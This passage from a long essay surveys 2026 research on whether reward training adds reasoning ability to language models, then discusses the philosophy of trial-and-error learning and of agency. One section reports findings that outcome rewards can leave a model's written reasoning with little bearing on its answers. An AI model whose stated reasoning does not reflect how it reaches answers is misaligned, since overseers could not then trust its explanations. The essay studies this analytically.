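Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but doesn't take it beyond the base model's range. That range is less useful than it sounds, because a base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts also produces 255 wrong solutions, and someone has to identify the correct one. If the model usually gets the problem right after reward training, nobody has to sort through its attempts.

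### Right answers from wrong working

With hundreds of attempts, a model might also get the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23 per cent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64 per cent chance in 1,024.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had 25 such problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and had written at least one sound solution for 24 of them. It had seven in AIME 2024. The researchers set one aside as unclear and found sound working for five of the other six. Programming problems give better evidence, because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The base models overtook the trained ones on those problems too.

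But judging the working isn't simple. Yue and colleagues print several solutions as examples of the base model's correct reasoning, including one to a problem about the belongings of 900 residents of a town. The model eventually uses the right formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the answer, 73, is correct. The model was lucky in a sense, but it was far from picking a number at random. It may be able to solve somewhat fewer AIME problems than its score suggests, but lucky guesses can't easily explain the programming results.

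### Changing the model at random

If reward training mostly brings out what a base model can already do, a much cruder method might work as well. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a pretrained model and added small random numbers to all the connection strengths in each copy. They scored every copy on 200 training problems and kept the best 50, which then voted on the answer to each new problem. They used the scores only to choose which copies to keep, not to work out how to improve them.

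With the same amount of computing for training, the random method matched or beat GRPO and other standard methods in most tests, on models with between half a billion and eight billion parameters. The comparison favours the random method, because it compared a vote of 50 copies with a single answer from each trained model. The best single copy did much worse than the 50 together, though still better than the original model. The standard methods also improved when the researchers took a vote over 50 answers from each trained model.

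Gan and Isola also achieved similar accuracy without the vote by training a single model to imitate the solutions of the best 50 copies. On GSM8K, this raised a small Qwen model's score from 58.8 to 74.9 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent for the vote.

Some of the improvement came from formatting answers in a way the marking program accepted. Gan and Isola analysed the random method's gains on GSM8K for a model about twice as large. Questions that the original model had solved, but in a format the program rejected, accounted for 19.0 percentage points, and questions it had got wrong accounted for 12.3. About three-fifths of the gain was due to formatting. GRPO's gain on the same questions was also partly due to formatting, so a higher score after reward training doesn't always mean better reasoning.

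Random changes worked only on models with enough pretraining. The method didn't improve GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and it scored close to zero when it started from a model with no pretraining. On GSM8K, every random change to the smallest Qwen model made it worse, while 64 per cent of those to the largest left it as good as before or better. Apparently a large pretrained model has so many good variants close by that a training method needs little guidance to find one. These results are strong evidence that pretraining is important on these tests, but weaker evidence about long reward training on harder problems, because the random method's gains levelled off as Gan and Isola added more copies, and they leave open how far the method can go.

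### One token in 25

Researchers can find out more precisely what reward training adds by transferring its effects to the base model a little at a time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a Qwen model with four billion parameters and a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model solved 10.00 per cent in a single attempt and the trained model solved 19.32 per cent.

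The researchers then had the two models write solutions together. Before each token, both models ranked the possible next tokens. If they ranked the same token first, the base model picked the token in its usual, partly random way. If they ranked different tokens first, which happened for about 4 per cent of tokens, the solution continued with the trained model's first choice. The combination solved 18.44 per cent of the problems, achieving about nine-tenths of the gain from training.

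Four per cent is more than it sounds, because the combined solutions averaged 6,217 tokens and so contained about 250 borrowed tokens each. Each borrowed token also affects everything the base model generates after it, and these solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Still, the base model generated 96 per cent of the text, so it evidently had most of the mathematics it needed.

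The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and then continue without further help, it solved 13.23 per cent of the problems. That one word accounted for about a third of the gain, and the later borrowed tokens contributed more. Of those that Zhang and colleagues examined in successful solutions, three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and very few were words like "wait".

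The trained model wrote "wait" nearly six times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. When the researchers inserted "wait" into the base model's solutions by a fixed rule, its score fell to 4.48 per cent, so pausing to reconsider seems to help only in the right places. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reward training may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong.

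They also tested the simplest version of the claim that reward training only brings out what is already there. If training just made the base model's most likely solutions even more likely, the same improvement should be possible without rewards. A known sampling method approximates this by raising the probability of each solution to the fourth power, so that a solution twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On an easier set of problems, this method raised the base model's score from 71.10 to 73.45 per cent, while reward training raised it to 84.37. On AIME problems, the sampling method brought no consistent gain. Reward training must therefore also raise the probability of some choices that were not the base model's most likely ones.

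In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues compared the three ways of writing solutions over many attempts:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% | 18.98% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% | 41.69% |
| 64 | 43.29% | 51.85% | 54.73% |
| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% | 67.50% |

The base model caught up with the trained one at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the combination did better than the trained model, so a model can apparently get most of the benefit of reward training while losing less variety. Its lead over the base model is less certain and could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show that reward creates lines of reasoning the base model could never have produced.

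### Does the working produce the answer?

These experiments rest on the assumption that a model reaches its answer through the solution it writes out, which isn't always true. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off at different points and made it answer immediately. If a model cut off near the beginning already gave the same answer as it did after its full reasoning, the rest of the reasoning had made little difference.

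Researchers trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved, but on 19 of the 40 the model's reasoning mattered less to its answer than before training. Where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Reasoning reliably became more important only on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Showing the model a few good worked solutions before reward training largely corrected the problem.

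Written reasoning that looks like deliberation is therefore not enough to show that a model compared its options before answering. The reward depends on the answer, so training does not require the model to use its written reasoning if it can reach the answer without it. This objection is weaker for long competition problems, where Zhang and colleagues could change the outcome by changing what the model had written.

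### Simple skills in long chains

So far, reward training might seem to make a model more reliable without giving it new abilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that greater reliability can itself produce a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, its chance of solving the whole problem is

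$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

or about one in 400. If training raises its success on each step to 70 per cent, the chance becomes

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.168$$

or about one in six. The model doesn't have to solve a single five-step problem during training, because it can earn frequent rewards on the steps. This is a way round the long corridor.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four invented systems of calculation, so that the problems could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. In one system, each state is three letters, and combining two states means adding them letter by letter, counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on, and returning to A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other systems used coded journeys along a line, knitting instructions that could cancel each other out, and turns of a Rubik's cube.

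The researchers rewarded Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only for problems with one operation, 3,200 from each system, then tested the models on 800 problems that required two to five operations in a row. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 per cent of those at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60 per cent. A model's success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of its success rates on the separate steps, as the argument predicts.

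Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well, while the Qwen models declined much less. GRPO maximises the average reward, so it can weaken a skill that few problems require if this improves results on many others.

Whether the ability to solve the longer problems was new depends partly on how ability is defined. A model that fails 128 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 2 per cent. In Wang and colleagues' five-step example, the untrained model would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, and one success would be enough for Yue and colleagues to count the problem as within its range. Wang and colleagues, however, say that a model lacks an ability if it can't produce a solution in a realistic number of attempts.

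Their definition fits ordinary usage better. We wouldn't say that someone can play a sonata if they would get through it only once in 400 tries. The choice of definition doesn't matter much for whether a learner can solve problems unlike those it was rewarded on. These models received no reward for problems with more than one operation, yet learned to solve problems with up to five. As with Epstein's pigeons, separately rewarded skills combined in a new situation, but the experimenters had chosen skills that they knew would be enough. The models could presumably already follow a series of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that they learned from reward how to break a problem into steps.

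### Lessons at the edge of ability

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to directly extend the range of problems a model could solve, by making problems it had never solved useful for training. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how soon it first succeeded, from the easiest, which it solved on the first attempt, to the hardest, which it never solved.

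They then picked ten problems that the model could solve only after more than 32 attempts, and ten slightly harder ones that it could not solve. A stronger model wrote detailed solutions to these 20, and the first model learned to imitate them. Next, the researchers trained the model with ordinary GRPO on problems that were hard for it but that it solved often enough to learn from. They repeated the cycle three times, sorting the problems again each time because the model had improved.

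They did this with five models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of 500 other mathematics problems. Averaged over models and tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points from its level before training, whereas with ordinary reward training it fell by 0.5 points. By Cai and colleagues' count, the five models had between them left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. After the curriculum they could solve 226 of these, but could no longer solve 38 others that they had solved before.

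The average for ordinary reward training combines very different results. Ordinary training raised pass@256 across the three tests by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for a Llama model. Yue and colleagues' finding that the range shrinks therefore does not hold for every model, even without a curriculum.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Some of Cai and colleagues' counts disagree with their percentages. For one model, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the reported count is 86. Some of the starting scores are also strikingly low. In 256 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 23.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems and 12.2 per cent of those from 2025, while a base model of the same size and family solved 68.33 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' 120 AIME problems, which include both years. The test conditions may have held the models back. If so, some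 of the gain may have come from learning to cope with those conditions, much as some of Gan and Isola's gain came from formatting.

The gain also can't be due to reward alone. Each cycle includes only 20 written solutions, but they show the model how to solve problems it could not learn to solve from reward, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model extends a model's range. A student who reads a few worked examples and then practises learns in a similar way, and we don't usually say that the practice added nothing. The experiment shows that reward training and a little teaching can together take a model past its earlier limits, but not how far reward would have taken it without the teaching.

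### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, solved mathematical problems that had been open for many years. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous one in May in a single attempt. Not long before, researchers at Apple had argued that such models' reasoning was an illusion, because their accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. A model with such weaknesses can still do original mathematics, just as KataGo could beat the best human Go players and still fail to detect a ring of stones.

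Open problems rule out some of the doubts about competition questions. The model could not have remembered a solution from pretraining, because nobody had written one, and guessing a final answer would not have produced the proof that the task required. The model, or at least everyone who had worked on the question, had a problem in Duncker's sense, which is a goal that one does not know how to reach, and the model found a way to reach it.

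That shows competence, but not where it came from. Most comparisons of models before and after reward training involve much smaller models and problems with known answers. Making the same comparison for an open problem would require giving the problem to the base model many thousands of times and checking every attempted proof.

Even then the result might be hard to interpret. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it would complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If reward training raised that rate to 99 per cent, it would succeed more than a third of the time. The mathematical knowledge behind every step could have come from pretraining, yet without reward training the model would almost never have finished the proof. Both kinds of training would then have been necessary, and it would be unclear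 how much each had contributed to the solution.

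## Whether selecting among trials is itself problem solving

Several psychologists and philosophers have argued that all problem solving, including the human kind, consists of producing possible solutions and keeping the ones that pass a test. If they are right, finding a proof after many failed attempts does not show that a system was lucky rather than clever. A system that learns from reward is already solving problems, and we can ask only how well it does so.

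### A lock with ten dials

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) wrote that human problem solving "involves nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". He had in mind work such as proving a theorem, in which a mathematician transforms known statements into new ones, checks whether each looks closer to the goal, and abandons lines of reasoning that make no progress. Harder and less familiar problems take more trials.

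Selectivity makes an enormous difference to how many trials are necessary. Simon's example is a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with 100 settings. If a burglar can find out only whether the door opens, the number of combinations is

$$100^{10} = 10^{20}$$

and on average the burglar has to try half of them. At one a second, this would take about 1.6 trillion years. But suppose the lock is faulty, and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting. The burglar can then set one dial, leave it alone and move on to the next. Each dial takes about 50 tries, so all ten take

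$$10 \times 50 = 500$$

tries, or a little over eight minutes. The clicks have turned a product into a sum.

The saving depends on how small a part of the solution each clue confirms. If a click came only when both dials in a pair were right, each pair would take about 5,000 tries, and all five pairs would take 25,000, or about seven hours. Stored values gave the learner in the corridor of twenty rooms the same kind of clue, but only after it had first reached the reward.

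Simon saw the same pattern in evolution, and illustrated it with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins them into larger units, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption at each part, Tempus takes thousands of times as long per watch. Stable units help Hora in the same way that clicks help the burglar, and stable simple organisms helped complex ones evolve in the same way. Simon concluded that processes no more sophisticated than those of evolution are enough to explain how people make huge searches manageable.

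Clues can also mislead a search. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, compares several kinds of search. A thief guessing the four-digit number for a stolen bank card learns from a wrong guess only not to repeat it. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser can keep adding more until the yield drops. But if a low dose of a blood-pressure drug helps a little, a medium dose hardly helps and a high dose helps a lot, a doctor who starts low and follows every improvement will settle on the low dose. Only a jump to a very different dose would reveal the better one, so even a selective search may need some blind trials.

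### From the amoeba to Einstein

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the much broader claim that blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". A trial is blind if the learner doesn't already know whether it will work. Trials can be blind without being equally likely. Campbell argued that anyone who learns something really new has to go beyond what is already known, and since nobody can know in advance which way to go, they can only try things blindly and keep what works.

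People's guesses often don't seem blind. A burglar who knows that owners like to use birthdays as codes will try birthdays first. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* (1991) argues, as Campbell did, that such knowledge came from earlier trials whose successes somebody remembered. But if every informed guess counts as the result of earlier blind ones, it is hard to imagine an observation that would prove Campbell wrong.

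Cziko answers that the claim could have been false, for instance if people acquired knowledge by passively absorbing impressions. He also admits exceptions, such as a locksmith who presses a blank key into a lock and cuts it using the marks it picks up, without trying a series of keys. Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, likewise calculates how to change each connection, while Campbell's process would try changes and keep the good ones. Cziko argues that such methods can get stuck, like the doctor with the low dose, and may then have to start again from random values. He adds that the methods themselves must have come from earlier variation and selection.

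Policy-gradient methods fall between the two. They try actions before the results can be known, as Campbell requires, but then calculate how to change the network. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) observes that more than fifty years of argument had not settled whether Campbell was right, and suggests that neither side had properly defined creativity or blindness.

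In *All Life is Problem Solving*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1999) applies trial and error to all living things. He describes three stages: a problem, attempted solutions, and the elimination of those that fail. A problem arises when something upsets an organism's expectations, which may be inborn and unconscious. The organism then tries one movement after another until one removes the problem. Popper thought that an amoeba does this and that Einstein's method was basically the same.

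Popper located the difference between an amoeba and a scientist in the last stage, the elimination of errors. An amoeba's expectation is part of the amoeba, which may die if the expectation is badly wrong. A scientist puts a hypothesis into words, so that both the scientist and other people can attack it. Popper's example was his friend John Eccles, a brain scientist who believed that signals pass between nerve cells electrically. Under Popper's influence, Eccles stated the theory precisely enough for experiments to refute it, and from 1951 he and his colleagues largely did so themselves. Neither a cat in a puzzle box nor a program in ordinary reward training looks for evidence that its method is wrong, so the world or the trainer has to eliminate the errors.

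### Explaining intelligence without assuming it

Dennett (1981) argues in "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", an essay in *Brainstorms*, that we should have expected the pattern that Campbell and Popper find everywhere. Psychology has to explain intelligence, and it can't do so by putting a clever supervisor in the head, because it would then have to explain the supervisor. Darwin explained how living things come to be well designed without assuming a designer. The law of effect offers a similar explanation of well-adapted behaviour, since rewards can strengthen useful responses mechanically. Dennett thought this was why psychologists kept returning to the law, even though behaviourists had repeatedly failed to explain all learning with it.

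He supports this with an argument about what learning is. Suppose that a system learns by redesigning itself. The new design contains information that the old one lacked, and this has to come from somewhere. If a programmer supplies all of it, the programmer has done the designing. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the designing happened earlier, when the old design was produced. Otherwise the old design left part of the new one undetermined, and an accident inside or outside the system helped determine it. Most accidents don't improve anything, so the system can do better than chance only if it can reject the bad ones. It therefore needs something that produces candidates and something that tests them, a combination programmers call generate-and-test.

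The part that produces candidates can produce very good ones. A strong chess player considers only a few moves, most of them sensible. If that judgement is inborn, it came from natural selection, and if the player acquired it, it came from earlier learning. Dennett accepts the awkward consequence that nobody can tell just by watching whether a stroke of genius is a new invention or the late result of much older ones. Researchers face the same difficulty when they ask how much of a language model's proof comes from pretraining.

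Dennett's argument assumes that a complete psychology is possible and that its most basic operations are simple enough for a machine. Someone who thinks intelligence can't be broken down in this way will not accept it. Even with these assumptions, it shows only that generate-and-test is necessary for intelligence, not that it is sufficient. It also implies that the simplest selecting processes have no intelligence at all, because otherwise the explanation would be circular. Such a process can be part of a problem solver without being one itself. Dennett similarly notes that the mathematician Henri Poincaré was a genius although none of his parts was.

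### Trials in the world and trials in the head

When a creature learns from reward, its first mistake may be fatal. A creature that can test an action in its head before performing it is safer and learns faster. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) ranks creatures partly by this ability and names each kind after someone whose ideas it illustrates. These people include Skinner, the leading behaviourist of his time, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied how tools add to their users' intelligence. Each kind in the table is a special case of the one above it.

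| Creature | What it tries | What weeds out failures |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The design it was born with | Death |
| Skinnerian | Actions | Lack of reward afterwards |
| Popperian | Possible actions | A test in the head beforehand |
| Gregorian | Possible actions, with the help of words and other tools | The same test, using what other people have found out |

Testing an action in the head works only if the head contains information about the world. That information only has to favour, more often than not, the actions that would succeed outside. Dennett warns against imagining it as a small copy of the world, in which a little hot stove would have to burn a little finger. Michie's matchboxes would be at the Skinnerian level. The Sokoban networks do at least a little of what Popperian creatures do, because they drop a route when it runs into a wall.

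Dennett also shows how much a creature can achieve without understanding what it is doing. Beavers build dams that take months to finish and solve several problems for them. The solution came from natural selection, while the beavers seem to be trying to stop the noise of running water. When a researcher called Wilsson played them recordings of that noise, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

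### Does evolution solve problems?

If producing variants and keeping the successful ones is enough for problem solving, then evolution solves problems, although it has no mind. Popper accepted this. In his account, a change in the environment gives a species a problem, and mutations are attempted solutions. Most mutations kill the organisms that carry them, which eliminates the failed solutions. Dennett is more guarded. He writes of the "intelligence, or pseudo-intelligence" of instinct, which he attributes entirely to natural selection.

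Popper's usage leaves out the goal, which is part of the ordinary idea of a problem as Duncker defined it. A species doesn't want to survive, and extinction is a failure only to an observer who has survival in mind. One can use the word "problem" this way, but then very little is required to be a problem solver. A population of bacteria that becomes resistant to a drug would qualify, even if no single bacterium had learned anything.

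Popper later gave natural selection a smaller role. Niemann (2014), in *Karl Popper and the Two New Secrets of Life*, reports that Popper traced nature's creativity mainly to the problem-solving activity of organisms in a 1986 lecture at the Royal Society. Niemann gives the example of a herd of gazelles. If the leaders like tree leaves and take the others to them, a slightly longer neck becomes an advantage, and selection spreads it through the herd. The animals' preferences set the direction of this change. One of Popper's texts from this period is titled "A World without Natural Selection but with Problem Solving", so he evidently thought that problem solving could exist without natural selection.

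### Where new ideas come from

Marvin Minsky objected that rewarding success doesn't explain where new ideas come from. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he describes one of his early learning machines, which had forty units connected more or less at random. After each success, a reward made the connections that had just been used more likely to be used again. The machine soon learned to get through easy mazes but never hard ones. In a long maze, the same unit might produce a good turn at one point and a bad one at another, and the reward then made both turns more likely. Rewarding only the last few moves would have avoided this, but the machine could then have learned only short solutions.

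Later methods deal with this part of the objection fairly well, since Q-learning corrects each action in each situation separately. New ideas are harder to account for, because a reward can strengthen an action only after the learner has performed it, and so can't explain why the learner did it the first time. Simon's burglar has all the dial settings available from the start, and can use the clicks to find the right ones, but not to come up with the idea of drilling through the door.

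Defenders of trial and error can reply that variation, not reward, is supposed to supply the new ideas. Cziko distinguishes two ways of supplying them. One is to try a fixed set of candidates, as when a person tries each of ten keys in a locked door and fails if none fits. The other, which is more powerful, is to build new candidates from parts of old ones, keep the best and vary those in turn. Epstein's pigeons did something similar when they combined pushing and climbing, though only once.

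Colin (2020), in *Intentions and Creative Insights*, tried to reproduce the pigeons' performance in a computer model. Experience with earlier tasks helped the programs learn a new one much faster, and their expected reward rose in a way Colin compares to a person's sense of sudden progress. But a more elaborate program, which could group its actions into larger units, did not show the insight Colin had expected, so having suitable parts and a way to combine them was apparently not enough to produce it.

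Minsky's objection therefore refutes the view that reward explains everything about learning, but not the broader view. It does show how much the broader view depends on a source of trials that it doesn't explain. Simon and Newell's theory of problem solving had the same gap, since it left open where a problem space comes from.

### When everything counts as reward

The linguist Noam Chomsky criticized Skinner's use of the word "reinforcement" in his 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. The word has a clear meaning in the laboratory, where a rat presses a lever more often after a press is followed by a pellet. Skinner extended it to people who talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, and to writers who are reinforced by the thought of readers they will never meet. Chomsky pointed out that in such cases the reinforcer need not reach the person, or even exist. Calling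 something reinforcing is then just a roundabout way of saying that the person likes or wants it. The law of effect becomes impossible to refute, because one can always suppose that something reinforced whatever a person did.

Dennett makes much the same complaint, although he defends a version of the law. He imagines two chess computers that play each other all night and improve. In the morning, nobody knows which games they played, but we can still predict a computer's next move by working out which move is best. A follower of Skinner could make the same prediction in the same way and then claim that the computer must have been rewarded overnight for "similar" moves, but this reward history would add nothing to the prediction.

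In another of Dennett's examples, a man hands his wallet to a robber. Skinner would have to say that something in the man's past had trained him to do it. Dennett agrees that we would have to accept this explanation if people kept handing over their wallets after the robber showed them the gun was empty. The tests with spoiled food follow a similar logic.

The original charge does not apply to machines, because researchers can look up when a program received its reward. Dennett accuses behaviourists of inventing a reward for curiosity to explain awkward results, but in a program even that reward has to be a definite calculation. The charge does apply when someone sees a language model solve a new problem and says that training must have rewarded it for something similar. Unless they can say in advance what counts as similar, they are like Skinner's follower with the chess computers.

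Behaviourism's central idea survived Chomsky's review, which is often credited with helping to end the movement. Simon (1992) denied that the cognitive psychology of the following decades had destroyed the older schools. He described the "if this, then do that" rules in his own models of thinking as natural descendants of the behaviourists' links between stimulus and response.

The most prominent recent defender of trial and error is Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that intelligence rests on learning from experience, which means doing things and seeing what happens. He gave the examples of infants, who wave their arms and look around, and squirrels, which learn without a teacher to show them the right answers. Language models, in his view, learn mainly to imitate what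 people say. Sutton's theory is broader than the law of effect, because he thinks a learner should also build a model of the world from everything it perceives, not only its rewards.

Sutton's claim that animals learn a great deal without being shown correct answers is well supported. His view is less secure for machines, because the reward training of language models depends on what they learned in pretraining. Campbell could have answered that human writing itself records a very long process of trial and error. That may well be true, but then people carried out most of the trials, and the model learned the results from their writing.

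### Three claims about the same lock

People who disagree about whether trial and error is problem solving are often defending different claims. The most modest claim is that the process finds solutions. This requires that the trials include a solution, that something recognises it, that the process keeps it, and that there is enough time. Nobody has to want the solution. A motor that turned the ten dials at random and stopped when the door opened would meet every condition except having enough time. Evolution and MENACE meet all four for at least some problems.

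To call the search selective, one must also show that partial results indicate where a solution lies and that the process uses them to choose its next trials. A motor that stopped each dial at a click would search selectively. The thief with the bank card could not, however clever, because no partial result indicates where the solution lies. The corridor learner begins to search selectively only once it has found the reward.

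The claim that the learner grasps the problem is much stronger. The learner would have to represent what its trials are for and how they help, and use this knowledge when circumstances change. If someone left the safe open, for example, a burglar would reach in and take the money, whereas the motor that detects clicks would keep setting the dials. Simon and Dennett explain how layers of selection might produce a system that understands what it is doing, but only experiments can show whether a given rat or program is such a system.

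## Whether learning from reward gives a system goals

Duncker's definition of a problem requires a creature with a goal, but people attribute goals to almost anything. They might say that the motor on the safe wants to open the door, or that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. Nobody seriously thinks the stone has a goal, but it is hard to say exactly why anyone should take the idea more seriously for a program that has learned to reach a reward. Philosophers have mostly looked for the answer in a system's history or inner workings. Several computer scientists instead ask how well assuming a goal predicts what the system does.

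### An indicator put to work

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action when thought governs it, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. As the bird explores, it pecks at some pellets and likes the taste, and a connection forms between that visual state and pecking. The case meets Dretske's three conditions:

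1. An internal state of the bird correlates with something in its surroundings, namely red pellets.
2. The bird learns to behave in a certain way, by pecking, when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

If the visual state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would have brought no extra food, and the connection would not have formed. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why it now causes pecking. Dretske concluded that the state has become a kind of belief that red pellets are present, and that it causes the pecking because of what it means.

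A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but an engineer connected that state to the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, changes the colour of its flowers in midsummer because of natural selection. Neither has learned anything, so neither acts in Dretske's sense.

Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement that agents learn without fully defending it, but suggests that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, defends the requirement more directly. An agent must have control, so the mechanism behind its behaviour must belong to it, and Räz argues that a mechanism comes to belong to an agent through learning. One of his examples is a simple program that has to block an attacker,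 who shows an arrow before each move. The designers choose how the program learns, but the program has to learn which way to move in response to each arrow.

### Why a picture classifier is not an agent

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Certain patterns of activity came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected those patterns to the label "panda" because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has the function of labelling pictures, but having a function isn't enough to make something an agent, since a heart has the function of pumping blood and isn't one.

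Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which an output has when it makes something worthwhile possible later. The learning must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must serve to increase feedback such as reward over a whole series of exchanges with the environment.

The learner that could stop at S or go on to M came to prefer going on. That step brought no reward itself, but the learner preferred it because it led to M, where a reward was available. AlexNet could not have learned anything like this, because its labels had no effect on which picture came next. Even if they had, its training method would only have compared each label with the correct one.

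### Who counts as an agent

Q-learning meets Butlin's condition because it passes credit for a reward back to the earlier actions that made it possible. A model-based program that learns where each action leads and then looks several steps ahead also meets the condition. Butlin also accepts Monte Carlo control, in which the learner records the total reward that followed each action and later prefers the actions with the best averages. This learner never represents where an action leads, but where it leads affects the totals. By the same reasoning, MENACE would seem to be an agent, since each of its moves affected which boxes it used next, and the result of the game changed the beads in all the boxes it had used.

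In Butlin's view, learning from reward is not enough on its own to make a system an agent. A program that learns which of ten grinder settings makes the best coffee faces what computer scientists call a bandit problem. Its choices bring different rewards but never change the situation it faces next, so Butlin doesn't generally count such programs as agents. He also excludes a planner that works out the best actions from a model its programmer supplied, because it has learned nothing.

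A trained system remains an agent after it is frozen and can no longer learn, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. A system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

In Butlin's view, an imitator is not an agent, even if it behaves exactly like one. Suppose engineers record what a trained Q-learner does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a network to copy it. The copy goes from S to M, as the original does. But its training only compared its outputs with the recorded actions, so the value of reaching M played no part in it, except as the reason the recorded actions were good.

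Text predictors fail for a similar reason. While a base model is learning to predict text, its guess about the next word does not change which text it sees afterwards. When people use the model to write, each word becomes part of its next input, but it never learned to choose words for that effect. Butlin adds that such a model could be a step towards an agent, because a system that predicts how a person will reply could use its predictions to choose what to say. He does not say whether language models later trained with reward qualify, but they would seem to, since each word they produce changes the text they continue from, and the reward depends on how the whole solution turns out.

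Butlin uses "goal" differently from how animal psychologists use "goal-directed". Adams's overtrained rats, which kept pressing a lever for pellets they had come to dislike, would have a goal in Butlin's sense, because they had learned to press it through the consequences of doing so.

### Why history matters

Butlin's argument for looking at history starts from the idea that agents can succeed or fail. A glacier changes the landscape, but it isn't supposed to achieve anything. A heart is supposed to pump blood because, on a leading theory of biological function, natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. Learning can set standards for success in a similar way when it preserves some connections or habits because of their effects.

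Such explanations need limits. A leaking gas hose may stay unmended because its fumes poison everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who restricts functions mainly to effects preserved by processes such as natural selection and learning from feedback. A part of a system can have such a function, but Butlin reserves goals for whole systems whose learning takes account of how their outputs change what happens next. We can explain an output by what it tends to contribute over a series of exchanges only if the system learns in this way.

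Another reason he doesn't rely on what happens just before an action is that an account based on reasoning in the moment would have trouble distinguishing the Atari program DQN from AlexNet. Both turn a picture into an output without much reasoning, but they differ in how they came to produce those outputs.

The standard objection to such theories is the swampman, an exact replica of a living adult that forms in a swamp by chance. It would walk to your house, make coffee and look for the milk, but on these theories it would not at first be an agent, because it has never learned anything. Butlin accepts this conclusion. Kasirzadeh and McGeer judge replicas differently. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, they argue that reinforcement learners, unlike programs built from fixed logical rules, can acquire abilities through practice and feedback, but they accept that a physical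 duplicate of a skilled creature would have the same skills. They add that in living creatures those skills would fade without further practice.

The swampman case has practical relevance because systems that learn by imitation already exist. One model, for example, solved more problems after learning to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. On Butlin's account, that training could not have given the model a goal, but someone who saw only its solutions could not tell. We may be able to learn what a system's behaviour is for from its history, but that history is a poor guide to what the system can do.

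### Acting on a model of what would happen

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that learn from reward can be agents in a minimal sense, and that those that use a model to search ahead have a form of agency we may reasonably call acting for reasons. A learner that goes on from S because its model predicts M and it values what M offers is acting on facts that count in favour of going on.

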